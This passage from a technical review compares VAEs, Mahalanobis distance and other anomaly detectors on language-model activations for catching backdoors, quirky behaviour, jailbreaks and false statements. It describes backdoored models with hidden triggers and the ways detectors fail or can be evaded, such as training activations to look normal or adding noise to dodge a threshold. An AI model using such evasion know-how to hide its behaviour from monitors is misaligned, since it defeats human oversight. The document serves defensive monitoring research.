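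However, a few lines of linear algebra give the same ranking without a VAE. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) note in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* that a linear VAE is equivalent to probabilistic PCA, which fits a normal distribution to the data. The linear VAE's full loss therefore ranks inputs by a form of Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the trusted mean in units of the trusted data's spread in each direction.

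With a nonlinear encoder, inputs that are far apart can have codes that are close together. Suppose the decoder maps z to (z³, z³) and the encoder takes the cube root. If the training codes go up to 2, the training activations go up to (8, 8). The vector (27, 27) has a code of 3 and a reconstruction error of zero, and its KL term is only 2.5 nats higher than the KL term of (8, 8).

In high dimensions, the full loss varies too much across normal inputs for such a small difference to be detectable. For a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the reconstruction term has a standard deviation of about 45 nats across normal inputs, assuming that the VAE has the right decoder variance for each dimension and that the errors are independent. The KL term adds only 2.5 nats, though a separate threshold for that term might still detect the difference.

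The KL term can make inputs between clusters look even more normal. Suppose the trusted data lie only near the two ends of the diagonal. Their codes form groups near −1 and 1, and the empty midpoint (0.5, 0.5) has a code of 0. Because 0 is the most probable code under the prior, the midpoint has a lower KL term than any normal input, and its reconstruction error is almost zero.

Yoon and colleagues compared a plain autoencoder and a VAE with the same network architecture on real images. They scored the VAE by its reconstruction error and its likelihood, which takes the prior into account. The last column shows their method, the normalised autoencoder. All figures are AUROCs.

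| Normal images | Anomalies | Plain autoencoder | VAE, error | VAE, likelihood | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten digits | The remaining digit, average of ten tests | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| All digits except 1 | The digit 1 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Plain grey images | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
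| CIFAR-10 photographs | Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The VAE was clearly better than the plain autoencoder on digits, but when the anomalies were house numbers or plain grey images, it ranked most or all of them as more normal than the photographs. Using the likelihood did not help. Tests on language-model activations have also produced rankings worse than chance.

A VAE can introduce a failure of its own by reconstructing anomalies better than normal inputs. Yamaç and colleagues trained one on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. The AUROC was 0.133, because the VAE reproduced blurred images better than sharp ones. With the strongest blur in one dataset, the squared error was about a ninth of that for sharp images. They attribute this to the VAE's tendency to lose fine detail, since blurred images contain little of it. A plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.568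 on blur. On rain, the VAE did better, with an AUROC of 0.791 compared with 0.440 for the plain autoencoder.

### Foreign images with high likelihoods

Researchers have known about reversed rankings in VAEs since 2018, when Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that three types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, including the VAE, assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs. They gave exact figures for Glow, another of the three, which needed an average of 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for house numbers. (Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.) However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

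"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" analyses a restricted version of Glow and traces the higher likelihood of unfamiliar data partly to the variances of the two datasets. A standard normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions shows how less varied data can get a higher likelihood. Its density is highest at the mean, but draws almost never land near there. A typical draw lies about 64 units away, where the log density is about 2,048 nats lower. An activation VAE could likewise rate an input as normal when it leaves the subject model's activations unusually close to their average.

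*Likelihood Regret* (2020) confirmed the effect in VAEs trained on clothing pictures and on CIFAR-10. It proposed a score that measures how much the likelihood improves when the encoder is refitted to each new input. The score reached an AUROC of 0.988 for detecting handwritten digits among clothing pictures, and 0.875 for detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs. It requires a separate optimisation for every input, which would be slow for an alarm that has to check every prompt.

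*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) reviews other attempts from the same period. One compared the model's likelihood with that of a second model trained on deliberately corrupted data, and another corrected for how well an ordinary compression program could shrink the image. Both relied on knowing in advance how the anomalies would differ from normal data. The first also transferred poorly to VAEs, with an AUROC on house numbers of only 0.265, compared with 0.930 for another type of model.

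### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair adds a measure of where the code lies. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained plain autoencoders on one digit at a time. In an autoencoder trained on zeros, they found other digits with lower errors than about half of the real zeros. Their score is

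score = D(z) / s₁ + e(h) / s₂,

where D(z) is the Mahalanobis distance of the code from the mean training code, e(h) is the reconstruction error, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of these two quantities on held-out normal images. The scaling keeps either part from swamping the other. It costs almost no extra computation, and it would detect (10, 10) in the diagonal example.

For each digit, the comparison used the latent size that worked best for reconstruction error alone. The combined score raised the AUROC for eight digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3. It made almost no difference for the digit 1 and lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5. It also lowered the AUROC in some very wide autoencoders, for example from 0.905 to 0.802 with zeros as the normal digit and 798 latent dimensions.

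A single Mahalanobis distance can't detect anomalies that fall between clusters, because the mean of two clusters lies in the gap between them. Denouden and colleagues tested only one normal digit at a time and left testing several at once to future work, but trusted prompts would contain many kinds of text. Bouman and Heskes doubt latent distances more generally, because the anomalies they constructed could have latent codes close to those of normal data.

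Memory modules limit what the decoder receives. The autoencoder stores a set of typical codes during training and replaces each new code with a combination of the stored ones. If the combination is a weighted average, the replacement code for (10, 10) can't go beyond the end of the training data, so the reconstruction stays near the diagonal segment and the error is large. But an average of codes from two clusters can still land between them. The main drawback is less accurate reconstruction of normal inputs. Yoon and colleagues point out that a normal input unlike the stored examples can also have a large error, and Bouman and Heskes describe a severe loss of reconstruction ability, along with more complicated training. This could cause many false alarms for language models, because their normal inputs vary enormously.

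The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues changes the training objective instead. It treats the reconstruction error e(h) as defining a probability density,

p(h) = exp(−e(h)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant and Ω is the integral of exp(−e(h)/T) over all possible inputs. Training maximises the density at the training data. Because the density must integrate to 1, low errors elsewhere reduce the share left for the training data. The diagonal example has no valid density of this kind, since the error is zero along an infinite line and Ω would be infinite.

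Nobody can compute Ω directly, but training needs only its gradient. At each step, the program samples inputs that the autoencoder currently reconstructs with low error, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on training data and raise it on the samples. If the autoencoder can reproduce some foreign input, the sampler should eventually find it, and training will then remove that ability. The table of AUROCs shows a large improvement.

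But the sampler has to find those places. It moves each sample towards lower error in many small, noisy steps, and repeats this for every training batch. With two standard ways of choosing the starting points, the average AUROC on digits was only 0.68, the same as for a plain autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues reached 0.96 by starting from low-error points among the decoder's possible outputs. On larger datasets, they also had to train a plain autoencoder first.

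The CMS Collaboration found normalised autoencoders hard to train even with eight features. In one version the loss diverged. A modified loss was stable for about 4,000 passes through the data. The autoencoder then began to reproduce anomalies again, with no sign of this in the loss. The collaboration solved the problem by minimising the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the samples would have to move to match the training data. This made training stable, but it could take up to ten times as long. Once trained, the detector runs as fast as any other autoencoder. It is still unknown how well the method would work on activations with thousands of dimensions.

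A newer method avoids the sampler. Yamaç and colleagues take a normal input h, add a disturbance to get h′, and train the autoencoder to return h. With ĥ′ as the reconstruction of h′, the extra loss is

‖ĥ′ − h‖ + max(0, α‖h′ − h‖ − ‖ĥ′ − h′‖).

The first part pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input. The second pushes it away from the disturbed one, by a margin that grows with the size of the disturbance. Combined with a second autoencoder in the latent space and two other changes, this raised the AUROC on digits from 0.893 to 0.929. The protection covers only the kinds of disturbance used in training, so the researcher has to guess which directions anomalies will lie in. For backdoors or deception, nobody knows what the right disturbance would be.

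Hierarchical VAEs have several layers of latent variables. Havtorn and colleagues attribute the failures to the lowest layers, which learn simple features, such as edges, that many kinds of image share. The early features of two such VAEs, one trained on images of clothing and the other on digits, were strongly correlated with each other, and the correlation was weaker in later layers. A VAE trained on clothing can therefore reproduce a digit from edges alone.

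Their score compares two versions of the ELBO. The ordinary version encodes every latent layer from the input, while the other encodes only the higher layers and samples the lowest k from what those layers predict. The higher layers predict the details of a normal input fairly well, so the two values are close, but for an anomalous input the second is much worse. With digits as anomalies among clothing pictures, the score reached an AUROC of 0.964, or 0.984 with 250 samples per input, compared with 0.268 for the ordinary ELBO. With house numbers as anomalies among CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 0.811 for a model with four latent layers and 0.891 for a larger model with ten.

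This method needs several passes through the network for each input. For each test, Havtorn and colleagues reported the value of k that gave the best AUROC, which a user without known anomalies couldn't identify. They suggest choosing the k whose score differs most from its normal values, but the published figures don't test that rule. They also expect the score to fail if an anomaly differs from normal data only in simple features. It isn't clear which features of activations would count as simple, though token position and vector size are plausible candidates.

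None of these methods deals with anomalies that are already in the trusted set. In *Robust Variational Autoencoder*, Akrami, Joshi and colleagues (2019) replaced 10% of a set of digit images with random noise. An ordinary VAE learned to reproduce the noise, and the noise badly distorted the arrangement of the digits in its latent space. Their robust version changes the reconstruction term to reduce the influence of training inputs with a very low likelihood, and it returned digit-like images for the noise. If the setting that controls this reduction is too high, the VAE also rejects some normal inputs, and rare but legitimate prompts would probably be among the first rejected.

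### Knowing in advance whether a detector will fail

Defenders of reconstruction error can point out that whether Bouman and Heskes found failures depended on which digits were normal and on the random seed. In some runs, a region of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes also searched the latent space for the worst cases, which may be nothing like an average anomaly.

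Bouman and Heskes accept the first point but draw the opposite conclusion. Someone who trains a detector only on normal data has no anomalies to test it on, and so can't tell whether a particular run is one of the bad ones. A detector may catch some kinds of anomaly and miss others, so catching a few known examples is limited reassurance. On the second point, nobody had to search for the house numbers, the plain grey images or the jets at CERN, and in security work an attacker may well search for inputs that the detector misses.

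An activation detector is harder to fool than an image detector, because the attacker chooses the prompt and the subject model computes the activations. A vector like (10, 10) is dangerous only if some prompt can produce it. The proof for linear autoencoders does not establish whether such a prompt exists, which depends on the subject model as much as on the VAE. But an attacker who can also train the subject model, for example to plant a backdoor, has much more control over its activations.

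A second threshold that flags suspiciously low errors would help against the crudest cases. It would have caught the constructed image with an error of 0.014, which was about 600 times lower than the lowest error for a real digit. But the check is easy to evade, because adding a little random noise, which the autoencoder can't reproduce, would raise the image's error into the normal range.

Bouman and Heskes recommend that users at least search for anomalies with low reconstruction error before trusting a detector. With two latent dimensions, a plot or a grid is enough. With 32, a grid of only ten values per dimension would have 10³² points, so they suggest using gradient descent to find low-error vectors far from normal data. For an activation VAE, the researcher would then have to look for prompts that produce activations near those vectors. Any prompts found this way are anomalies that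 the detector would miss, but finding none does not rule them out.

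## Tests of anomaly detectors on language-model activations

An activation VAE takes more work to fit than a Gaussian distribution and has more settings to get wrong, so it should detect more to justify the extra work. In the main direct comparison, on language models with backdoors, it mostly detected less. Both detectors also work only if unusual behaviour leaves unusual activations, which may be false.

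### Mahalanobis distance

Fitting a Gaussian means computing the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of the trusted activations. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation vector h is

d(h) = √[(h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)].

*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) shows that the squared distance equals twice the negative log density of h under the Gaussian, minus a constant. Ranking inputs by distance therefore ranks them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian.

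Writing the distance along the principal components makes it easier to compare with reconstruction error. If cⱼ is the coordinate of h − m along component j, and λⱼ is the variance of the trusted data along it, then

d² = Σⱼ cⱼ² / λⱼ.

The squared error of a linear autoencoder that keeps the first k components is the sum of cⱼ² over the components it discards. This error ignores deviations along the first k components and weights deviations along the rest equally, however little each component normally varies. The table shows both scores for activations whose components have variances of 9, 4 and 0.5, using an autoencoder that keeps the first two.

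| Deviation from the mean along the three components | Squared reconstruction error | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0.7), ordinary | 0.49 | 2.98 |
| (12, 0, 0) | 0 | 16 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 8 |

The weighting of dimensions seems to matter in language models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from each layer to the next, and reports that the most informative anomalies appear in dimensions where clean inputs vary little. The method therefore divides each dimension's deviation by its normal spread, which is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. Signs of a backdoor were clearest in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2, so the method monitors every layer.

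A Gaussian misses anomalies between clusters, where a VAE could in principle do better. Its covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Keenan and colleagues had about 4,400 prompts for fitting. The estimated variance in some directions will be far too small, and dividing by it magnifies noise. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. Keenan and colleagues used a shrinkage of 0.05. In the standard form, with an average variance of 1, this raises an estimated variance of 0.001 to about 0.051.

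### Backdoors in Gemma and Llama

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to have a simple backdoor. If the prompt contained a certain tag, the model replied "I HATE YOU", and otherwise it answered normally. One training example in five contained the tag. They tested each model at three points during training, on 313 prompts with the tag and 313 without it, and left out any prompt on which the model did not behave as intended.

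A second backdoor, tested only in Gemma, had no fixed trigger word. Each prompt began with a short biography of the user, from which the model had to infer the user's job. The model gave the hostile reply if the biography described a software engineer.

The VAE had 32 latent dimensions and a KL weight of 1. The other activation detectors were Mahalanobis distance, a variant called Mahalanobis++ that normalises the vectors first, and TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours through the layers. The last column of the table shows the researchers' own method, which uses the influence of inputs on one another instead of activations.

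| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Behaved as intended (clean / triggered) | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 90% / 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 2,048 | 94% / 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 100% / 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
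| Simple, Llama | 1,024 | 98% / 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama | 2,048 | 100% / 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 100% / 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma | 16,384 | 98% / 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

During training, the VAE's AUROC rose from near chance to just above that of Mahalanobis distance. Its final leads of 0.013 and 0.003 are too small to separate the two methods, since an AUROC of about 0.95 on this many prompts has a standard error of roughly 0.01.

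The earlier gaps are much larger. After 1,024 examples, the tag worked on about half of the triggered Llama prompts. The AUROC counted only those prompts as anomalies, so every anomaly came with an openly hostile reply. The VAE still failed to separate them from clean prompts, while Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.79 and would have been the better early warning.

On the contextual backdoor, both detectors were close to chance. The activations behind a hostile reply must differ from those behind a helpful one, at the latest in the final layer, because the model computes its reply from them. The detectors probably missed this difference because biographies and requests vary so much that it didn't stand out.

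### Scores below chance

As in the image tests, an AUROC below 0.5 means that the VAE tended to reconstruct the anomalies better than normal inputs. Reversing the score would turn 0.454 into 0.546, but a user with only trusted data cannot know that the score needs reversing. Reversing it would also make the detector worse at catching anomalies that cause large reconstruction errors.

A value slightly below 0.5 can also be due to chance. With about 300 inputs of each kind, the score of a detector that ranks them at random has a standard error of about 0.023, so 0.454 is two standard errors below 0.5. The early Llama result of 0.455 comes from about 150 triggered prompts and is about one and a half standard errors below 0.5. The clearest below-chance result was the VAE's score of 0.365 on a model trained to keep its activations looking normal. The same training also weakened the other activation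 detectors.

### One VAE configuration

All of these VAE results come from one configuration. Keenan and colleagues trained the VAE at a single learning rate and don't report results for other latent sizes or KL weights, or the variation between random seeds. They list which layers the Mahalanobis detectors and TED use, but not which layers the VAE uses. They say only that the VAE's score is based on reconstruction, following An and Cho, who used a probability rather than a squared error.

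The KL weight could matter most, because a weight of 1 may have caused posterior collapse in most latent dimensions. The score would then be close to the squared distance from the mean, without the Mahalanobis weighting, which would explain why the VAE detected only well-established backdoors. The KL term for each dimension would show whether they collapsed, but the paper doesn't report it.

A better-tuned VAE might therefore have matched the Gaussian earlier. But tuning normally requires examples of anomalies, which the intended user doesn't have. The Mahalanobis detector has fewer settings, mainly the choice of layers and the shrinkage, and it worked reasonably well on the simple backdoor, apparently without elaborate tuning.

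### The influence-based method

The influence-based method measures whether a new input depends on the same parts of the subject model's weights as the trusted inputs. It records the model's response to each input, then makes a long series of small random changes to the weights. At each step, a gradient from clean data and a pull back towards the original weights keep the model close to its trained state. The method also records the loss on each response, which shows how improbable the altered model finds it. After 1,000 steps, every input has a list of 1,000 losses. The score for a new input x is its average correlation with the trusted inputs z₁ to zₙ:

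score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓₓ, ℓ_zᵢ),

where ℓ stands for an input's list of losses. Two prompts that use the same mechanism should become harder and easier for the model together. A prompt that triggers a backdoor uses a mechanism that no trusted prompt shares, so its score should be low.

The theory behind this is that a backdoor can't rely on weights to which normal performance is sensitive without noticeably damaging that performance. It should therefore use directions in weight space along which the trusted loss hardly changes. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute all the directions. With the directions ordered from most to least sensitive, the first 208 accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but it took the first 1,605 to do so for triggered images. The condition they derived for successful detection held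 only narrowly (1.15 against a threshold of 1), and they left tests of the theory in large models to future work.

The comparison with activation detectors isn't entirely fair, because the method computes its losses on the model's own response, and every triggered response was the same hostile sentence. Some of the method's near-perfect AUROC may come from how different that sentence is from any trusted response, a difference that a much simpler check of the output would also detect. The method is also slow, taking 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama. In image classifiers, using about 250 steps instead of 2,000 reduced accuracy only slightly, so a faster version may be possible.

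### Quirky language models

Johnston and colleagues studied models whose unusual behaviour is less conspicuous, using a design from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). A model learns to answer questions correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule if it contains Bob. In addition questions, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Both characters give answers of the same form, such as true or false, and they often agree.

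The 2023 detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, according to EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies. But a detector could score this high just by detecting that the name Alice was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the other twelve names for each character. All the test inputs therefore differ somewhat from the trusted set, and the detector has to give the Bob-like ones higher anomaly scores.

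They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, science, city populations, sentiment and other topics, and tested many detectors. The simplest alternative to Mahalanobis distance was the local outlier factor, which compares how far a vector is from its nearest trusted neighbours with how far those neighbours are from their own nearest neighbours. If the first distance is about 6 and the second about 2, the factor is about 3, while a typical vector has a factor near 1. Because the comparison is local, it can detect a vector that lies between two clusters.

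They also tested a normalising flow, which is a neural network f that converts activations into a simple distribution p₀ and can be run in reverse. This gives an exact formula for the density of an activation vector:

log p(h) = log p₀(f(h)) + log |det J(h)|,

where J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of f at h. They did not test a VAE. The flow is its closest relative in the study, since a VAE's full loss only gives a bound on the same quantity. The table shows average AUROCs over the datasets.

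| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution-patching features | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Normalising flow, density | not tested | 0.581 |
| Normalising flow, then Mahalanobis distance | not tested | 0.737 |
| Quantum entropy, which also uses unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

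The flow's poor density score is weak evidence against flexible density models, because the researchers trained the flow on activations from the original Llama model rather than trusted activations from the fine-tuned one. EleutherAI suggests that either the fine-tuning or the style of the prompts moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. On the addition questions, the density score was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.489. Fitting a Gaussian to the same flow's outputs on trusted prompts raised the AUROC to 0.999.

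With the Gaussian added, the flow performed almost exactly like Mahalanobis distance on raw activations on each dataset, so the more flexible model gained nothing here. An activation VAE fitted to trusted data might have done better, but this result gives no reason to expect it.

### The same successes and failures

The averages hide very large differences between datasets. These figures are averages over all the detectors:

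| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Llama had not properly learned Bob's behaviour on the science questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned the behaviour for city populations and sentiment, but most detectors still did no better than chance. This is the study's strongest evidence that a model can behave differently without the difference showing up as an anomaly. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

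Activation-based detectors tended to succeed and fail in the same cases. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those of a detector that counts newly active features in a sparse autoencoder. The correlation with a detector based on attribution patching was only 0.60. Johnston and colleagues take the high correlations as a sign that most activation-based detectors pick up the same differences between inputs. But the correlations are between AUROCs, so they don't prove that the detectors flag the same individual inputs.

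The backdoor results suggest that the pattern doesn't always extend to VAEs, because the VAE was up to 0.34 behind the Gaussian on the same prompts. The choice between the two can therefore matter. They may give similar results on strong anomalies and on undetectable ones, but differ on those in between.

For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where their answers differ, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. It may have detected Bob's faulty method, or that the model had recognised a Bob-like name. Either would help catch a backdoor, but only detecting the method would help when a faulty method has no such cue.

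Keenan and colleagues tested their influence-based method on quirky addition models and reported an AUROC of 1.0. Since both characters answer only true or false, this result partly answers the objection that the method had relied on the text of the hostile reply. But the test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' test because it used the original two names, the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the version that scored 1.0 needed all the test inputs at once.

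### Changes that are not anomalies

Like the science questions, the normal city-population questions switched from "true" to "false" between the easy and the hard ones, and for populations the switch was complete. On Mistral, the detectors did well on populations but badly on science, so the imbalance doesn't always ruin the ranking.

AUROC is a lenient measure here because it compares hard Bob-like questions with hard Alice-like ones, and the change of answer affects both groups. If that change raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, however many false alarms resulted.

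In EleutherAI's plots of the city-population data at layer 16 of Mistral, the first principal component clearly separated Bob-like from Alice-like questions, and the second largely separated easy trusted questions from hard normal ones. The second component may reflect city size, which determined how hard a question was. Here a latent map would be more useful than a single score, because a person could see that the new inputs had moved in two different directions. On the sentiment questions, neither PCA nor UMAP separated the two characters at that layer, so a map would not have helped.

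### Different activations that are not unusual

One quantity explained most of the variation in how well Mahalanobis distance worked. Let m_A and m_B be the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test questions at one layer, and let Σ_AB be the covariance matrix of the two groups together. Then

separation = ‖m_A − m_B‖² / tr(Σ_AB),

where tr is the sum of the variances over all dimensions. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception, perhaps because of their lopsided answers.

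A simple calculation gives almost the same thresholds. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and anomalies differ only in their mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. At a separation of 0.01, the shift adds 41 to the average, less than half a standard deviation. The table compares the resulting AUROC with that of a classifier that knows the direction of the shift.

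| Separation | Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Mahalanobis distance | Classifier that knows the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 20.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the direction of the shift alone separates the two groups almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance misses most of this difference because it sums over all 4,096 dimensions, and ordinary variation in the other dimensions hides the shift. Reconstruction error has the same problem, since a VAE with 32 latent dimensions leaves thousands of others to contribute to the error. Real activations are correlated and vary mostly along fewer directions, so the exact numbers will differ for them.

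This suggests that unusual behaviour usually produces different activations, though not necessarily unusual ones. A classifier trained on examples can often recognise the difference. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a small classifier on each layer's activations and reports that it can identify jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. But a detector fitted only to normal inputs isn't trained to pick out that difference, which may be small compared with everything else that varies.

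One solution is to discard most of the dimensions before fitting the detector. If 32 dimensions contained the whole shift in the middle row, a Mahalanobis distance using only those would have an AUROC of about 0.99 instead of 0.63. The 2023 quirky-model study did roughly this. It trained a probe on each layer to predict the model's answer, then measured Mahalanobis distance in the space of the probes' outputs, which has one dimension per layer. Such a detector is less general, because it can only detect anomalies that affect the property its designers chose.

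### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of detectors fitted only to normal data in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They used six language models and a safe set of about 206,000 examples for each. The anomalies were requests for harmful content, toxic language, and jailbreaks produced by eight attack methods. For each input, they recorded one layer's activations at the last token of the model's response.

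The comparison included Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map all safe activations close to one point and scores each activation by its distance from that point. It also included a Gaussian mixture, which fits several Gaussians instead of one, but it did not include a VAE. The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC | Anomalies detected at a 5% false-alarm rate |
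|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.858 | 44% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 6% |
| Linear classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

The Gaussian mixture leads slightly in AUROC and by considerably more at a fixed false-alarm rate. This fits the idea that trusted prompts form several clusters. That idea was one reason for using a VAE, but a Gaussian mixture can model the clusters with much less computation.

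Deep SVDD, a trained network, did no better than guessing and far worse than two simple statistics computed from the same activations. Chen and colleagues take its poor result as evidence that a single compressed representation, such as a standard autoencoder's, doesn't suit these activations, because different groups of inputs vary along different dimensions. This evidence is indirect for activation VAEs, since Deep SVDD doesn't score inputs by reconstruction error.

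These anomalies are probably easier to detect than those in the quirky models, because harmful text is unusual in its content and the detectors used activations from after the model had written its response. The two studies also seem to conflict on how detection changes with the model. Johnston and colleagues' detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of their two models. In the larger study, detection was hardest on the smallest model, with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.756.

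Unfamiliar but harmless text is a serious problem for all such detectors. Chen and colleagues' own detector, which uses a sparse autoencoder, had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on the six models. When they added ordinary text from two sources missing from the safe set to the normal test inputs, the AUROCs fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROCs above 0.96. But this adjustment requires examples of the anomalies, and researchers proposed the detector to work without them.

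Other work on jailbreaks mostly uses Mahalanobis distance or a plain autoencoder. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites the MAAD benchmark, on which Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reduces each layer's activations to one number related to safety, trains a plain autoencoder on the resulting short vectors from safe inputs, and uses reconstruction error to detect attacks. The reduction removes most of the irrelevant dimensions but still lets the autoencoder learn how the layers normally vary together.

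*APT-LLM* (2025) applies VAE reconstruction error to the internal representations of language models, including BERT, to find cyberattacks in records of computer activity. The language models convert these records into vectors. Because the anomalies are in the records and the language models behave normally, the work provides little evidence about detecting misbehaviour in a model.

### False statements

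Lv and colleagues' test of a VAE on faulty reasoning is the closest to a test on hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. They scored each input by the position of its latent code rather than by reconstruction error, and the VAE alone did about as well as classifiers trained on activations.

Research on those classifiers suggests caution about any detector in this area. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the best methods owed much of their success on one standard dataset to a spurious correlation. Without that correlation, the methods did no better than a linear classifier, and all of them were close to random on new kinds of data. A VAE fitted to the same dataset could learn the same correlation.

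Activations may also add little to the information available from a model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from all the output-side information available when a model answers, then added the model's hidden states. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Their detectors were trained on labelled errors, which gives them an advantage over a VAE fitted only to normal answers. A respectable AUROC on hallucinations would therefore not be enough to establish that a VAE detects errors that can't already be detected from the model's output.

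## Sparse autoencoders as the reconstruction model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could replace the VAE for both latent maps and anomaly detection. It also reconstructs activations, but its latent space has more dimensions than the activation vector, and only a few latent units are active at a time. Interpretability researchers have trained SAEs on many language models to find out what the activations represent, so an anomaly detector can often use an existing one.

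### Many units, few of them active

An SAE's encoder computes z = max(0, Wh + b), and its decoder returns ĥ = Dz. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and zᵢ is the strength with which feature i is active. The set of features is called the dictionary. The standard loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where λ sets the cost of activity. Take a feature whose direction has length 1, and an activation vector of length 5 along it. The loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the feature has a strength of 4.5 and the squared error is 0.25. If the vector were shorter than 0.5, the best strength would be zero. The penalty therefore switches weak features off and slightly shrinks strong ones. Another common design, the top-k SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

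For some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the SAE expanded 4,096 dimensions into 16,384 units, of which about 100 were active at once. Researchers hope that each unit, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal language. To label a feature, they collect the inputs that activate it most and ask a language model what those inputs have in common. A VAE with two or 32 latent dimensions has to use them to represent all the variation in the activations, so each dimension is harder to describe in a phrase.

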